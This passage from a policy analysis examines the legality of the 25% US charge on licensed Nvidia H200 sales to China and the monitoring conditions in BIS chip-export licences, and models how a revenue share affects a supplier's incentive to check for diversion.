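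A wider chip tariff would improve that chance, because the charge on H200s would look more like part of an ordinary import policy if the tariff also applied to many chips for American use. In September 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the government was looking to issue one, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reported that in late August the data-centre exemption was still in force and the government had not published a review of it due on 1 July.

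If a court found that Section 232 does not cover the tariff, the government would need another statute to authorize it. Dong argues that none exists and that the President would be levying a tax without authorization from Congress, which alone has the power to tax.

### Why the companies that pay have not sued

Nvidia and AMD are the obvious plaintiffs, since the charge costs them money. But if they persuaded a court to strike it down, the government could respond by refusing the licences. In the earlier example, Nvidia keeps $50 of a $100 sale after production costs and the tariff. It would keep $75 without the tariff and nothing without the licence. Even if Nvidia were certain to win in court, suing would pay off on future sales only if it thought the chance of keeping its licences was better than two in three.

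The exporters who challenged the harbour tax took no such risk, because they did not need the government's permission to ship shoes. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, about 4,000 similar claims were pending in the Court of International Trade. FindLaw's *Harbor Maintenance Tax Unconstitutional* (1998) predicted that the government would refund more than $1 billion.

Fritz and a second Cato Institute article both raise the possibility that chipmakers also fear retaliation in matters unrelated to these licences. Nvidia publicly praised the H200 arrangement as "a thoughtful balance". It was franker with investors in August 2025, warning that the 15% share might "subject us to litigation" (Lee, 2025, *Does White House Stand Between Nvidia and $50 Billion?*). Nvidia has less to lose by suing for a refund of the tariff it has paid now that it has stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, but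 it still relies on BIS for other licences.

### Who else could sue

Anyone else who wants to sue needs standing, the legal right to bring a case. In federal court, they must show an actual or imminent injury that the charge caused and that a ruling could remedy. Dong lists many candidates, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, AI companies that compete with the Chinese buyers, and American customers who have to wait longer for chips. The argument is that Trump would not have allowed the licences without the payments, so any harm from the licences can be traced to the charge.

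The weak point in a challenge by Nvidia's rivals is the remedy, because a court that struck down the tariff would not necessarily cancel the licences. If BIS kept granting them, Nvidia could sell to China more cheaply than before, so winning the case would leave its rivals worse off.

States that tax Nvidia's income avoid this problem, because their complaint is about the charge itself. Most states calculate a company's tax by multiplying its net income by the fraction of its sales made in the state and by the state's tax rate. If a $600 million tariff bill reduced Nvidia's net income by the full amount, a state with a tenth of Nvidia's sales and a tax rate of 8% would lose $4.8 million (the share of sales and the tax rate are invented). The government would presumably reply that without the arrangement there would have been no H200 sales to China, and no income from them to tax.

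Chinese buyers could in theory sue as customers of a taxed supplier, but Dong thinks it highly unlikely that they would want to. They would also struggle to show that the tariff had cost them anything, because Nvidia says it has not passed any of it on.

### The shareholder suit

In the only known lawsuit over the arrangement, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware on 14 January 2026, the day Trump signed the tariff proclamation (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). They alleged unlawful agreements with the White House and the Commerce Department, and possible conflicts of interest at the company. They argued that ECRA forbids the government to require payment in connection with a licence. The shareholders asked the court for access to Nvidia's records but did not ask it to cancel the arrangement. No outcome appears to have become public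 by early December 2026.

Delaware law lets shareholders inspect a company's records to investigate possible misconduct, and what they find can lead to a larger case. Intel sold the federal government a 10% stake in August 2025. A shareholder demanded records that November, according to The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026) reported that in March 2026 an investor sued Lutnick, the Commerce Department and Intel's chief executive, seeking money for alleged breaches of duty by Intel's leaders. A similar suit at Nvidia could make a judge consider whether the company's directors had agreed to an illegal payment. Such a suit would test the fee ban only indirectly, and damages against directors would not end the tariff.

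According to The Straits Times' *Lawyers suing Nvidia seize ‘gold mine’ in Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, investors filed at least four more suits against Nvidia in late 2026, accusing it of misleading them about smuggling and export controls. These suits do not depend on whether the charge for export licences is legal.

### What Congress has done

Congress could settle the two statutory questions without a lawsuit by amending ECRA or Section 232, but it had not done so by early December 2026. The bill most directly relevant to the licences is the AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January. The committee's amended version would let Congress block a chip licence by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The President can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually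 need a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop a sale that he favours.

The Senate put that bill into its version of the annual defence bill, along with two others, on chip smuggling and chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to keep all three in the final text. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill. The measures concern which chips and machines may reach China, and press accounts of them mention no change to the fee ban or the tariff.

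The charge itself may get more scrutiny from the congressional committees that write tax law. On 12 November, their senior Democrats opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. When their party takes control of Congress in January 2027, they will be able to subpoena the documents the Delaware shareholders are seeking.

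## The monitoring terms in chip export licences

If a court struck down the 25% charge, the security conditions on the H200 licences could stay in place. These conditions come from a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule lists nine certifications that a supplier must make to qualify for case-by-case review. Some cover the supplier's own sales or the performance of its chips, which it can check itself. The rest cover what happens in China, which the supplier mostly has to ask others about. The supplier may promise to send the certifications before export instead of attaching them to the application, so BIS can approve a sale before seeing them.

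### Limits on supply

The supply terms protect American buyers of chips. The supplier tells BIS how many units of the model it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. The total computing power of that model exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to those American customers, counted from the first commercial delivery to the date of the application. BIS measures both totals in total processing performance (TPP), which is the same for every chip of one model, so in practice the supplier may export one chip to China or Macau for every two it has shipped to those customers.

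Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy at the White House under President Biden, estimated that the rule would allow about two million chips like the H200 into China, according to The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. BIS had approved 879,868 AI chips by May 2026, less than half that number, so if Khan's estimate is right, the cap has not yet limited anyone.

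Another supply term may be harder to meet. The supplier must show that the exports will not delay any American order, existing or new, for any of its advanced chips, or take up factory capacity that could make similar or better chips for users in the United States. The News International cites a Reuters report that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Nvidia could sell its stock without using more factory capacity, but to fill the remaining orders it would have to make more than 1.3 million chips. It would then have to show that no American buyer needed that capacity, which is difficult when AI chips are scarce.

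Most of the evidence for these terms is in the supplier's own sales and production records. The phrase "for end use in the United States" is the hardest to verify, because a chip that Nvidia sells to an American distributor may end up abroad. Smuggled chips are also not counted towards the 50% cap, and Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, expected the cap to be difficult to enforce because Chinese companies have found other ways to get the chips.

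### The laboratory test

The supplier must state the chip's TPP, its memory bandwidth, the amount of memory packaged with it, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, and its peak power consumption. If any of these figures has changed since launch, the supplier must explain why. An independent laboratory must then confirm every figure except the power consumption.

The laboratory reviews every shipment but may test only a representative sample of the chips, which it chooses itself. It must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not own a stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the export beyond its testing fee. The supplier cannot export the chips until it has received the laboratory's certificate and sent it to BIS. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the supplier then loses access to case-by-case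 review until it names another.

The test guards against a supplier shipping a stronger chip than its licence allows. An ordinary H200 will pass because its TPP of 15,832 is about three quarters of the rule's limit, but a relabelled B200, a newer Nvidia chip with a TPP of about 36,000, would fail.

The laboratory's test of what a chip can do does not show who will use the chip, since one that passes will work equally well in a hospital's data centre and in a weapons laboratory. The result also does not show where the chip went, because the laboratory finishes its work before the chip leaves the United States. The rule does not require the laboratory to record serial numbers, which an inspector could later compare with those in a Chinese data centre.

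### Who will use the chips

According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the rule relies mostly on the ultimate consignee, typically the importing customer or a distributor, for information about how the chips are used. The supplier makes all the certifications below, but the consignee usually knows more about the facts they cover.

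| What the supplier certifies or submits | Who knows the facts | Evidence the rule asks for | Duty after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prohibited user will receive the chips or use them remotely, and nobody will put them to a prohibited use | The consignee and the data centre's operator | The supplier's confirmation, with no particular document | Continues, with no end date |
| The consignee's KYC procedures for keeping prohibited users out | The consignee | The consignee's description, which the supplier sends to BIS | No stated duty to update the description |
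| The intended remote users with links to China or seven other listed places | The consignee, or another party that knows the tenants | A list of names | No stated duty to add new tenants |
| Limits on rented computing and on passing on trained models | The cloud company and its tenants | The supplier's verification, through the consignee if necessary | Continues, with no end date |
| The consignee's physical security | The consignee | The supplier's description | No stated duty to report changes |

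The prohibited users include military bodies, military-intelligence bodies and companies on the Entity List. The prohibited uses include work on missiles and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

In its introduction to the rule, BIS writes that the consignee will use "rigorous" KYC procedures. The certification itself omits that word and only requires the supplier to obtain a description of the procedures and pass it on. The text sets no minimum for what the consignee must check, such as a tenant's owners or its reasons for needing so much computing power. Officials can still refuse a licence if they find the description inadequate, so they set the standard case by case.

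The list of remote users has a similar weakness, because it covers only the users the consignee intends to serve when the supplier applies for the licence. Suppose a Chinese cloud company names 40 tenants in March and signs up another in June that turns out to belong to a military contractor. If the tenant is a prohibited user, giving it access breaks the terms. But the published text does not require the cloud company to tell Nvidia about the new tenant or require Nvidia to ask. The general duty to report a material change applies only to information that reaches Nvidia.

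The limits on trained models apply if the consignee or end user rents out computing power. Neither the cloud company nor its tenants may, without BIS's agreement, transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user the licence does not name. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model on other hardware. The companies also may not give a prohibited user remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

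Chinese AI companies often publish their models' weights. Read literally, the term would stop a cloud company from publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s, but the rule does not mention publication. A company that trains models for itself and rents nothing out seems to fall outside this term, although its weights would be just as useful to an army. A chip supplier would also have trouble noticing a breach, because the weights of a large model fit on a few disks and can be copied without moving any chips.

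Khan expected the administration to have difficulty enforcing the KYC requirements on Chinese cloud companies. The supplier is the easiest party for US officials to punish, but it is poorly placed to verify how its chips are used. If a consignee gives Nvidia a false list of tenants and Nvidia passes it on in good faith, the company at fault is in China. BIS can cut off its future supplies but would struggle to collect a fine from it.

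### Duties missing from the published rule

The rule does not schedule inspections of the data centres that receive the chips or require the consignee to let an inspector in. It also does not require anyone to report regularly where the chips are, keep a log of who uses them or renew the certifications each year. BIS writes that it "will routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, but it does not commit to a method or a frequency.

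Individual licences may fill some of these gaps, but the government does not publish them. *Nvidias AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, describes how officials settle the conditions. The Commerce Department usually sends a draft licence with proposed conditions to the other departments that review applications. When they agree, Commerce may ask the applicant whether it can accept the conditions. The applicant can suggest changes, which go back to the departments for approval.

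In February 2026 Nvidia was at this stage with a licence for ByteDance. The government had said about two weeks earlier that it would approve the sale, but Nvidia had not accepted the KYC condition as drafted, according to a person familiar with the matter. The company replied that KYC was not the issue and that conditions had to be "commercially practical". It also called itself an intermediary that could not accept or reject conditions on its own, because its customers would have to comply with them. The customers would indeed do the work, though Nvidia signs. ByteDance later received H200s, but the final wording of its licence is not public.

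The companies that BIS approved are some evidence of how closely it vetted applicants. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) describes visits by *The New York Times* to the listed addresses of two of them. New Matrix, a 17-month-old firm approved to assemble H200s into servers, listed an address in a Beijing industrial park, where reporters found a bare shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The park's property managers had no record of the firm. New Matrix's owners have ties to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the United States put on the Entity List in 2024. At the address listed for Maginfra, which also appears to be an assembler, reporters found a small locked room with a few empty desks. Analysts believe Maginfra is an offshoot of Inspur, which is on the Entity List for working with the Chinese military.

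Two companies licensed to buy the chips have links to military suppliers. One of them, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology, runs part of its business from a data centre owned by Range, a company that provides cloud computing to a satellite programme of a provincial defence bureau.

None of this proves that anyone has misused a chip. Many companies register at an address where they do no work, and a firm that shares owners or staff with a listed company is not necessarily subject to the same restrictions. But an empty office is easy to discover, and the description of physical security must refer to a real building. Either BIS knew where New Matrix would assemble the servers and was satisfied, or it did not check. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, doubts that the Commerce Department or Nvidia is doing enough to ensure that companies follow the licence terms.

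Assemblers also complicate the KYC term. An assembler passes the finished servers to another company, whose tenants are the ones who need to be checked. If BIS treated the assembler as the ultimate consignee, the KYC procedures on file might come from a firm that never deals with those tenants.

The terms are also largely untested, because the first sizeable deliveries to the mainland came only in August 2026. Any evidence that buyers are keeping their promises would have to come from the few months since then.

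### Data centres approved in advance

BIS had already written terms with continuing duties for other countries. Under its Validated End User programme, the US government vets a foreign company once, and suppliers can then send it specified items without a separate licence for each sale. In October 2024 the bureau opened the programme to data centres and promised to review candidates against "detailed and verifiable criteria" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024).

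An approved data centre had to keep an inventory log of its chips and report to BIS twice a year. A log makes some kinds of diversion easier to detect. If suppliers' records show that 1,000 chips went to a data centre and its log lists 940, then 60 chips are unaccounted for. Under the H200 rule, BIS receives the suppliers' figures, but no one is required to keep an inventory log. A log is less useful against misuse by tenants, because a chip rented to a military laboratory stays in the data centre.

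In January 2025 BIS divided the authorisation in two, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The universal version let companies from the United States and some allied countries build data centres in much of the world under a single approval. They had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. The national version limited a company to specified places and a specified scale. BIS wanted the new versions to account for cases where one company owns a data centre, another guards it, a third owns the machines and a fourth uses them.

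Neither version covered data centres in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, so the H200 buyers there could never have used the programme. The stricter reporting duties applied in places the United States trusted more. BIS abolished the data-centre authorisation in November 2026, although the general programme for other validated end users continues.

### The remote-access rule

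The rule that abolished it also gave sellers new duties. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips had been renting them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as tighter controls reduced demand in China. BIS had long advised that selling computing power was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

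Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. A data centre therefore crosses the threshold of 12 million TPP when it provides 758 H200s, or 95 standard eight-chip servers, to Chinese companies. For the newer B200, National Law Review puts the figure at 334 chips.

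The threshold is a small amount of computing power for a large AI company. ByteDance's August delivery of H200s was about 13 times the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without a licence.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several sites. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which share work over a network. A licence may also be necessary if a customer from an unrestricted country rents the chips to train an advanced model for a Chinese company.

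BIS also reads a 2023 rule as requiring a licence when a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The two tests cover different cases. Renting 800 of a centre's 10,000 H200s to a Chinese company exceeds 12 million TPP but not 50%, while renting out 600 of 1,000 exceeds 50% but provides only about 9.5 million TPP. BIS says the 2023 rule has always had this meaning and that companies that broke it should report themselves.

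#### What sellers must now find out

Ordinarily, a supplier that sees no red flag may rely on what its customer says and need not look for more information. The remote-access rule reverses this for sales to foreign data centres. The supplier is expected to get information about the centre's KYC checks, including whether people or companies from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the centre's customers. If the centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows a licence is needed, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

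The supplier must keep records of these checks, according to a second National Law Review (2026) article. It must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's KYC guidance and warn it that a later change to the restricted use will need a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the notice must state that the company making the change has to get that licence.

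That duty lasts for the life of the chips. If a data centre in Malaysia serves only local customers when its chips arrive and later rents 800 H200s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, even though they have not moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the operator then needs a licence, whether or not it imported the chips. Under the H200 rule, by contrast, the supplier makes the promises about later use, often based on what the consignee tells it.

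The November rule also requires monthly reports on some sales. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, now requires a licence. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. The reports name the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users, and give the destination, product, quantity, TPP and date. They describe sales, so they would not show whether a chip left its data centre a year later. The published H200 terms require no monthly report on sales to China.

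#### Exceptions and doubts

A data centre does not need a licence under the 12 million TPP test if its computing power serves only a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content to users, and the company files a report with BIS. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) expects this exemption to help some social media and online shopping companies. Compliance is hard to check, because the same H200s that recommend videos can also train a language model. The rule also does not cover chips in American data centres, since they have not been exported, so it would not stop a Chinese company from renting 758 H200s in Texas.

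BIS may not have the power to do all this. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. The bureau also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which suggests the agencies disagreed about issuing it.

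Data centres that already provide significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS has not specified what it will consider in reviewing their applications, or what happens to a centre that applies in time but is still waiting at the deadline.

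## How a revenue share changes a supplier's reasons to check end use

Once a supplier has made the certifications a chip licence requires, it largely decides how hard to look for diversion. A simple model illustrates how a revenue share changes what a profit-seeking supplier gains from looking. The model's inputs are invented, so its results are not estimates of any real company's gains.

### The supplier's choice

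Suppose a supplier sells a chip at price p that costs c to make, and the government takes a share s of the price. The supplier's profit on each chip is

m = (1 − s)p − c

Some number D of the supplier's chips are heading for users the licence does not allow. If the supplier checks, it finds out and cancels those sales. If it doesn't check, it earns mD from them, where m is the profit per chip, but with probability π the government discovers the diversion and holds the supplier responsible. The supplier then pays a fine, F, and loses its licence, along with the profit of mQT it would have made by selling Q chips a year to lawful users for another T years.

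A supplier that lets the diversion go ahead therefore gains mD and expects to lose π(F + mQT). The gain from stopping the diversion, M, is the difference between the two:

M = πF + m(πQT − D)

M is also the most the supplier would spend on checks. If M is negative, the supplier makes more money by letting the chips be diverted.

The revenue share affects M only through m. The term πQT is the number of lawful sales the supplier can expect to lose if it lets the diversion happen, and D is the number of diverted sales it gains. The share makes both kinds of sale less profitable, so it weakens the supplier's reason to check when πQT is larger than D and strengthens it when πQT is smaller.

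### The effect of a 25% share

Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and costs $7,500 to make, which gives the supplier roughly Nvidia's gross margin. The supplier sells 100,000 chips a year to lawful users, its licences will last three more years, and 10,000 chips are about to be diverted. It has a 5% chance of being caught, and the fine is $600 million.

Without a revenue share, the supplier earns $22,500 per chip. If it ignores the diversion, it gains 10,000 diverted sales but expects to lose 15,000 lawful ones (5% of 300,000). The net loss of 5,000 sales costs it $112.5 million. Adding the expected fine of $30 million gives an M of $142.5 million.

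With a 25% share, the supplier earns $15,000 per chip and M falls to $105 million. The supplier would now refuse checks costing between $105 million and $142.5 million but still pay for cheaper ones. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of a server network that estimates chips' locations from signal delays at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

The result is worse if the diverted chips escape the charge. If a licensed Chinese buyer passes its H200s to the army, the government has already collected the tariff on them. But chips that go straight from Taiwan to a reseller in Malaysia, and from there to China, incur no tariff. The supplier then earns $22,500 on each diverted chip and $15,000 on each lawful sale it puts at risk. M falls to $30 million, assuming that the government would respond to diversion through Malaysia by cancelling the supplier's licences for China. Here a share weakens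 the reason to check at any level of detection, because it reduces what the supplier could lose but not what it gains from diversion.

If the chance of being caught is only 2%, the supplier expects to lose 6,000 lawful sales and gain 10,000 diverted ones. M is −$78 million without a share and −$48 million with one. The share makes diversion less profitable, but the supplier still does better by not checking. If the supplier pays no share on the diverted chips, M is −$123 million.

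With these inputs, even free checks would raise a supplier's profit only if the chance of being caught exceeded 3.1% without a revenue share, 2.9% with a share on every chip, or 4.4% with a share that is not collected on diverted chips. Outsiders cannot tell whether the real chance is above or below these thresholds. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS made 1,786 post-shipment verifications (checks after delivery) in fiscal 2025, but these covered all kinds of controlled goods, not only chips.

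The size of the effect also depends on how customs values the chips. If the importer declared the $7,500 production cost, a 25% tariff would be $1,875 per chip, and M would fall only to about $133 million.

### Fines and the chance of being caught

The idea of an expected fine comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published 1968) assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. For a risk-neutral offender, the deterrent is the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment, so a 5% chance of a $600 million fine deters as much as a 50% chance of a $60 million one.

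Raising fines costs the public less than catching more offenders, because a fine moves money from one party to another, while investigators and courts use up resources. Becker therefore found that the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral offenders is to catch very few and punish them extremely heavily.

The law prevents BIS from going far in that direction. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for ECRA, the maximum civil fine per violation is the greater of $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. BIS's *Penalties* page gives the adjusted figure as $374,474. Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* explains that this figure, which dates from January 2025, still applied in 2026 because a government shutdown had interrupted the price data needed to update it.

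For $30,000 chips, twice the transaction value is the higher of the two limits on any sale of more than six chips. The 10,000 diverted chips in the example are worth $300 million, which gives the $600 million fine. The supplier could pay more than that, because BIS might charge more than one violation over the same sale, and a company convicted of a wilful violation also forfeits the gross proceeds.

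Even so, the fine is a weak deterrent for a business with such high margins. Without a revenue share, the supplier earns $225 million on the diverted chips. If the fine were the only punishment, the supplier would gain from stopping the diversion only when the chance of being caught was above 37.5%. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that too many companies had seen export controls as "a cost of doing business", according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. He said that this had changed under the current administration, but a fine of twice the sale price is still only a cost of doing business for a company with a 75% margin and a small chance of being caught.

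David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, also considers the limit too low. He testified in February 2026 that ECRA's fines were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*. Two weeks earlier, BIS had announced a settlement of $252 million with the equipment maker Applied Materials, an amount Peters described as a statutory maximum. If that amount was twice the value of the sales, the sales were worth about $126 million.

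Peters suggested that penalties might start at four times the value of the transaction, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. In the example, that would add $30 million to M at a 5% chance of being caught, less than the $37.5 million that the 25% share takes away. To cancel out the share, the fine would have to be 4.5 times the value of the sale, or 9.5 times if the charge isn't paid on the diverted chips. Peters also warned against discouraging companies from reporting their own violations, and a much larger fine could do that. Bills in Congress could raise the fines, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

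Better detection would have a larger effect, because it raises the chance of losing the licence as well as the chance of a fine. Each additional percentage point on the chance of being caught adds $73.5 million to M without a revenue share and $51 million with one. Raising that chance from 5% to about 5.7% would offset the effect of the revenue share on M.

### The licence as a bond

Without a revenue share, the licence in the example is worth $6.75 billion in future profit, more than ten times the maximum fine. The licence works like a bond that the supplier forfeits if it misbehaves.

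Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied such bonds in ordinary markets. They asked why a company would supply good quality if customers could not judge quality before buying and no court would enforce its promises. Suppose a company caught cheating loses all its future customers. If competition has driven the price down to the cost of production, the company gives up no profit by losing them, so it cheats. If the price is well above cost, it has future profits to protect. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because people had to trust them with precious metals.

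A revenue share reduces the profit that the bond depends on. A 25% share lowers the value of the licence from $6.75 billion to $4.5 billion. The maximum fine stays the same because it depends on the value of the sale, not on how much the supplier keeps.

Klein and Leffler also saw that a higher price makes cheating more profitable. In their model, a high enough price still makes honesty the more profitable choice, provided that cheating doesn't let the company increase its output too much. At an interest rate of 5%, the increase must be less than 20 times its normal output. The condition compares future honest sales with the extra sales from cheating, much as the export model compares πQT with D.

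The crucial difference is the chance of detection, π, which is 100% in their basic model because every customer immediately learns of any cheating. At that rate, the supplier in the export example would risk 300,000 lawful sales to gain 10,000 diverted ones, so a higher margin would strongly favour honesty. When π is 2%, a higher margin mostly makes diversion more tempting.

Customers are also less useful as enforcers in export control than in fast food, where someone who buys a bad hamburger has a reason to go elsewhere. A buyer who diverts a chip got what it wanted, so the government has to discover the breach and end the relationship.

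Franchising offers some evidence that companies rely on the threat of ending a profitable relationship. *The Role of Residual Claims and Self-Enforcement in Franchise Contracting* (Lafontaine and Raynaud, 2002) reviews studies that found lasting profits for franchisees of McDonald's and several other chains. Chains also own a larger proportion of their outlets themselves in US states that restrict their right to terminate franchise contracts. This would make sense if chains found franchisees harder to control without the threat of termination.

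Lafontaine and Raynaud explain that this threat works only if there is a continuing profit to lose, some monitoring, and a practical way to end the contract. BIS can legally revoke a licence without notice, but the continuing profit is less secure. Nvidia has stopped its licensed shipments to China, and a supplier that expects no more licensed sales has no future profit from them to lose. In the example without a revenue share, M would fall to −$195 million, because the supplier would risk only an expected fine of $30 million to earn $225 million.

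### Making the supplier a gatekeeper

The person who diverts a chip is usually a buyer or reseller, but penalising the supplier can make sense because it can refuse a sale and US officials can reach it much more easily than they can reach a reseller abroad. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) uses the term gatekeeper liability for penalties on private parties who can disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

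Suppliers are imperfect gatekeepers, though. Kraakman was interested in people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries, whereas a supplier earns its normal profit on every diverted chip. The supplier also has less power after delivery, when it can withhold later shipments, parts and technical support but cannot take back the chips.

The model's π is the chance that the government discovers the diversion multiplied by the chance that it can then hold the supplier responsible. If these are 20% and 25%, π is the 5% used above. The second probability may be very low after an ordinary resale, because the supplier is liable only if it knew about the diversion. Monitoring terms can raise it, because a supplier that has promised to verify its customer's tenants cannot so easily claim that it had no responsibility to check them.

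If a monitoring term doubled the second probability to 50%, π would rise to 10% with no extra inspections. M would then be $510 million without a revenue share and $360 million with one. This suggests that the licence's wording could matter more than the 25% charge. But a term has this effect only if the supplier can be penalised for breaching it. A condition that only requires the supplier to forward a customer's description of its procedures may add very little.

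### What share contracts are good for

Businesses often choose to share revenue, so it must work well in some circumstances. A franchisee pays its chain a percentage of sales, and authors and publishers divide the income from books. Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995), in *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts*, explain such contracts by the need to motivate both sides. Each party does work that the other cannot easily observe, and each works harder if it keeps part of the revenue. The paper shows that a fixed percentage can be the best contract in this situation, and that adjusting it for each partner may bring little or no benefit.

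Lafontaine and Raynaud give a version with explicit mathematics. Sales are ae + br plus luck, where e is the franchisee's effort, r is the chain's effort, and a and b measure how much each contributes to sales. Effort costs the franchisee e²/2 and the chain r²/2. If the chain takes a fraction α of sales, the franchisee chooses effort (1 − α)a and the chain chooses αb. A larger share makes the chain work harder and the franchisee work less. The fraction that gives the largest total gain is

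α = b² / (a² + b²)

Franchisees typically pay 6% to 10% of revenue in royalties and advertising fees. Under this formula, an 8% share would be right if the chain's effort were about 0.3 times as important as the franchisee's, and a 25% share would be right if it were about 0.58 times as important.

An export licence fits this model poorly. The government's permission is essential, but the government makes no continuing effort to sell chips. If b is zero, the best share is also zero, and the government could collect its money through a fixed payment. The formula therefore gives no reason for a 25% revenue share in a chip licence. A share does reduce the supplier's effort to sell, which some supporters of export controls might welcome.

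A better argument for the share is that it reduces the supplier's risk. A supplier that owes a percentage pays less when sales are poor, so it is protected from part of the loss if Beijing blocks its chips. In the standard theory, a larger share makes sense when the paying party dislikes risk and sales are uncertain. But Lafontaine and Raynaud report that studies of franchising support the theory's predictions about effort, not the one about risk. The tariff also provides less protection than a true revenue share, because the importer owes it before the sale is complete.

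Neither argument concerns checks on end use. Lafontaine and Raynaud distinguish work that shows up in an outlet's sales from work that protects the whole chain. A share of sales rewards a franchisee for serving more customers, but the franchisee can also be tempted to save money on quality at the other outlets' expense. Chains therefore also use inspections and the threat of termination. Checking end use is like the second kind of work, because it is not measured by sales.

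### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission may be scarcity. It assumes that a supplier loses the profit on every diverted sale it stops, but when AI chips are in short supply, the supplier can usually sell the same chip to someone else. If the replacement sale earns the same profit, the only cost of stopping the diversion is the cost of the checks. At a 5% chance of being caught, M then rises to $367.5 million without a revenue share and $255 million with one. M is positive even at a 2% chance. A supplier with a long queue of lawful customers therefore has much more reason to be careful than one with unsold stock, although a revenue share still weakens that reason.

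The model also treats checks as either perfect or absent. Suppose a cheaper check stops only half of the diverted chips, and the chance that the government finds the rest stays at 5%. The supplier gives up $112.5 million in sales but reduces its expected fine by only $15 million, since it could still lose the whole licence over the chips that got through. Without a revenue share, its M is −$97.5 million. If halving the number of diverted chips also halves the chance of detection, M is about $79 million. So a government that wants companies to adopt imperfect checks should probably punish them less for the diversion those checks miss.

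Future profits should also count for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 10%, three annual payments are worth about 2.5 times one payment today, which would lower M without a share from $142.5 million to about $85 million.

ECRA also lets BIS ban a company from exporting any controlled item, which is a harsher punishment than the model includes. BIS issued 29 orders denying export privileges in fiscal 2025. Such an order against Nvidia is hard to imagine, but if a ban would cost the supplier $50 billion in profit, even a 0.5% chance of one would add $250 million to M. The government's share of the China sales would not reduce this amount.

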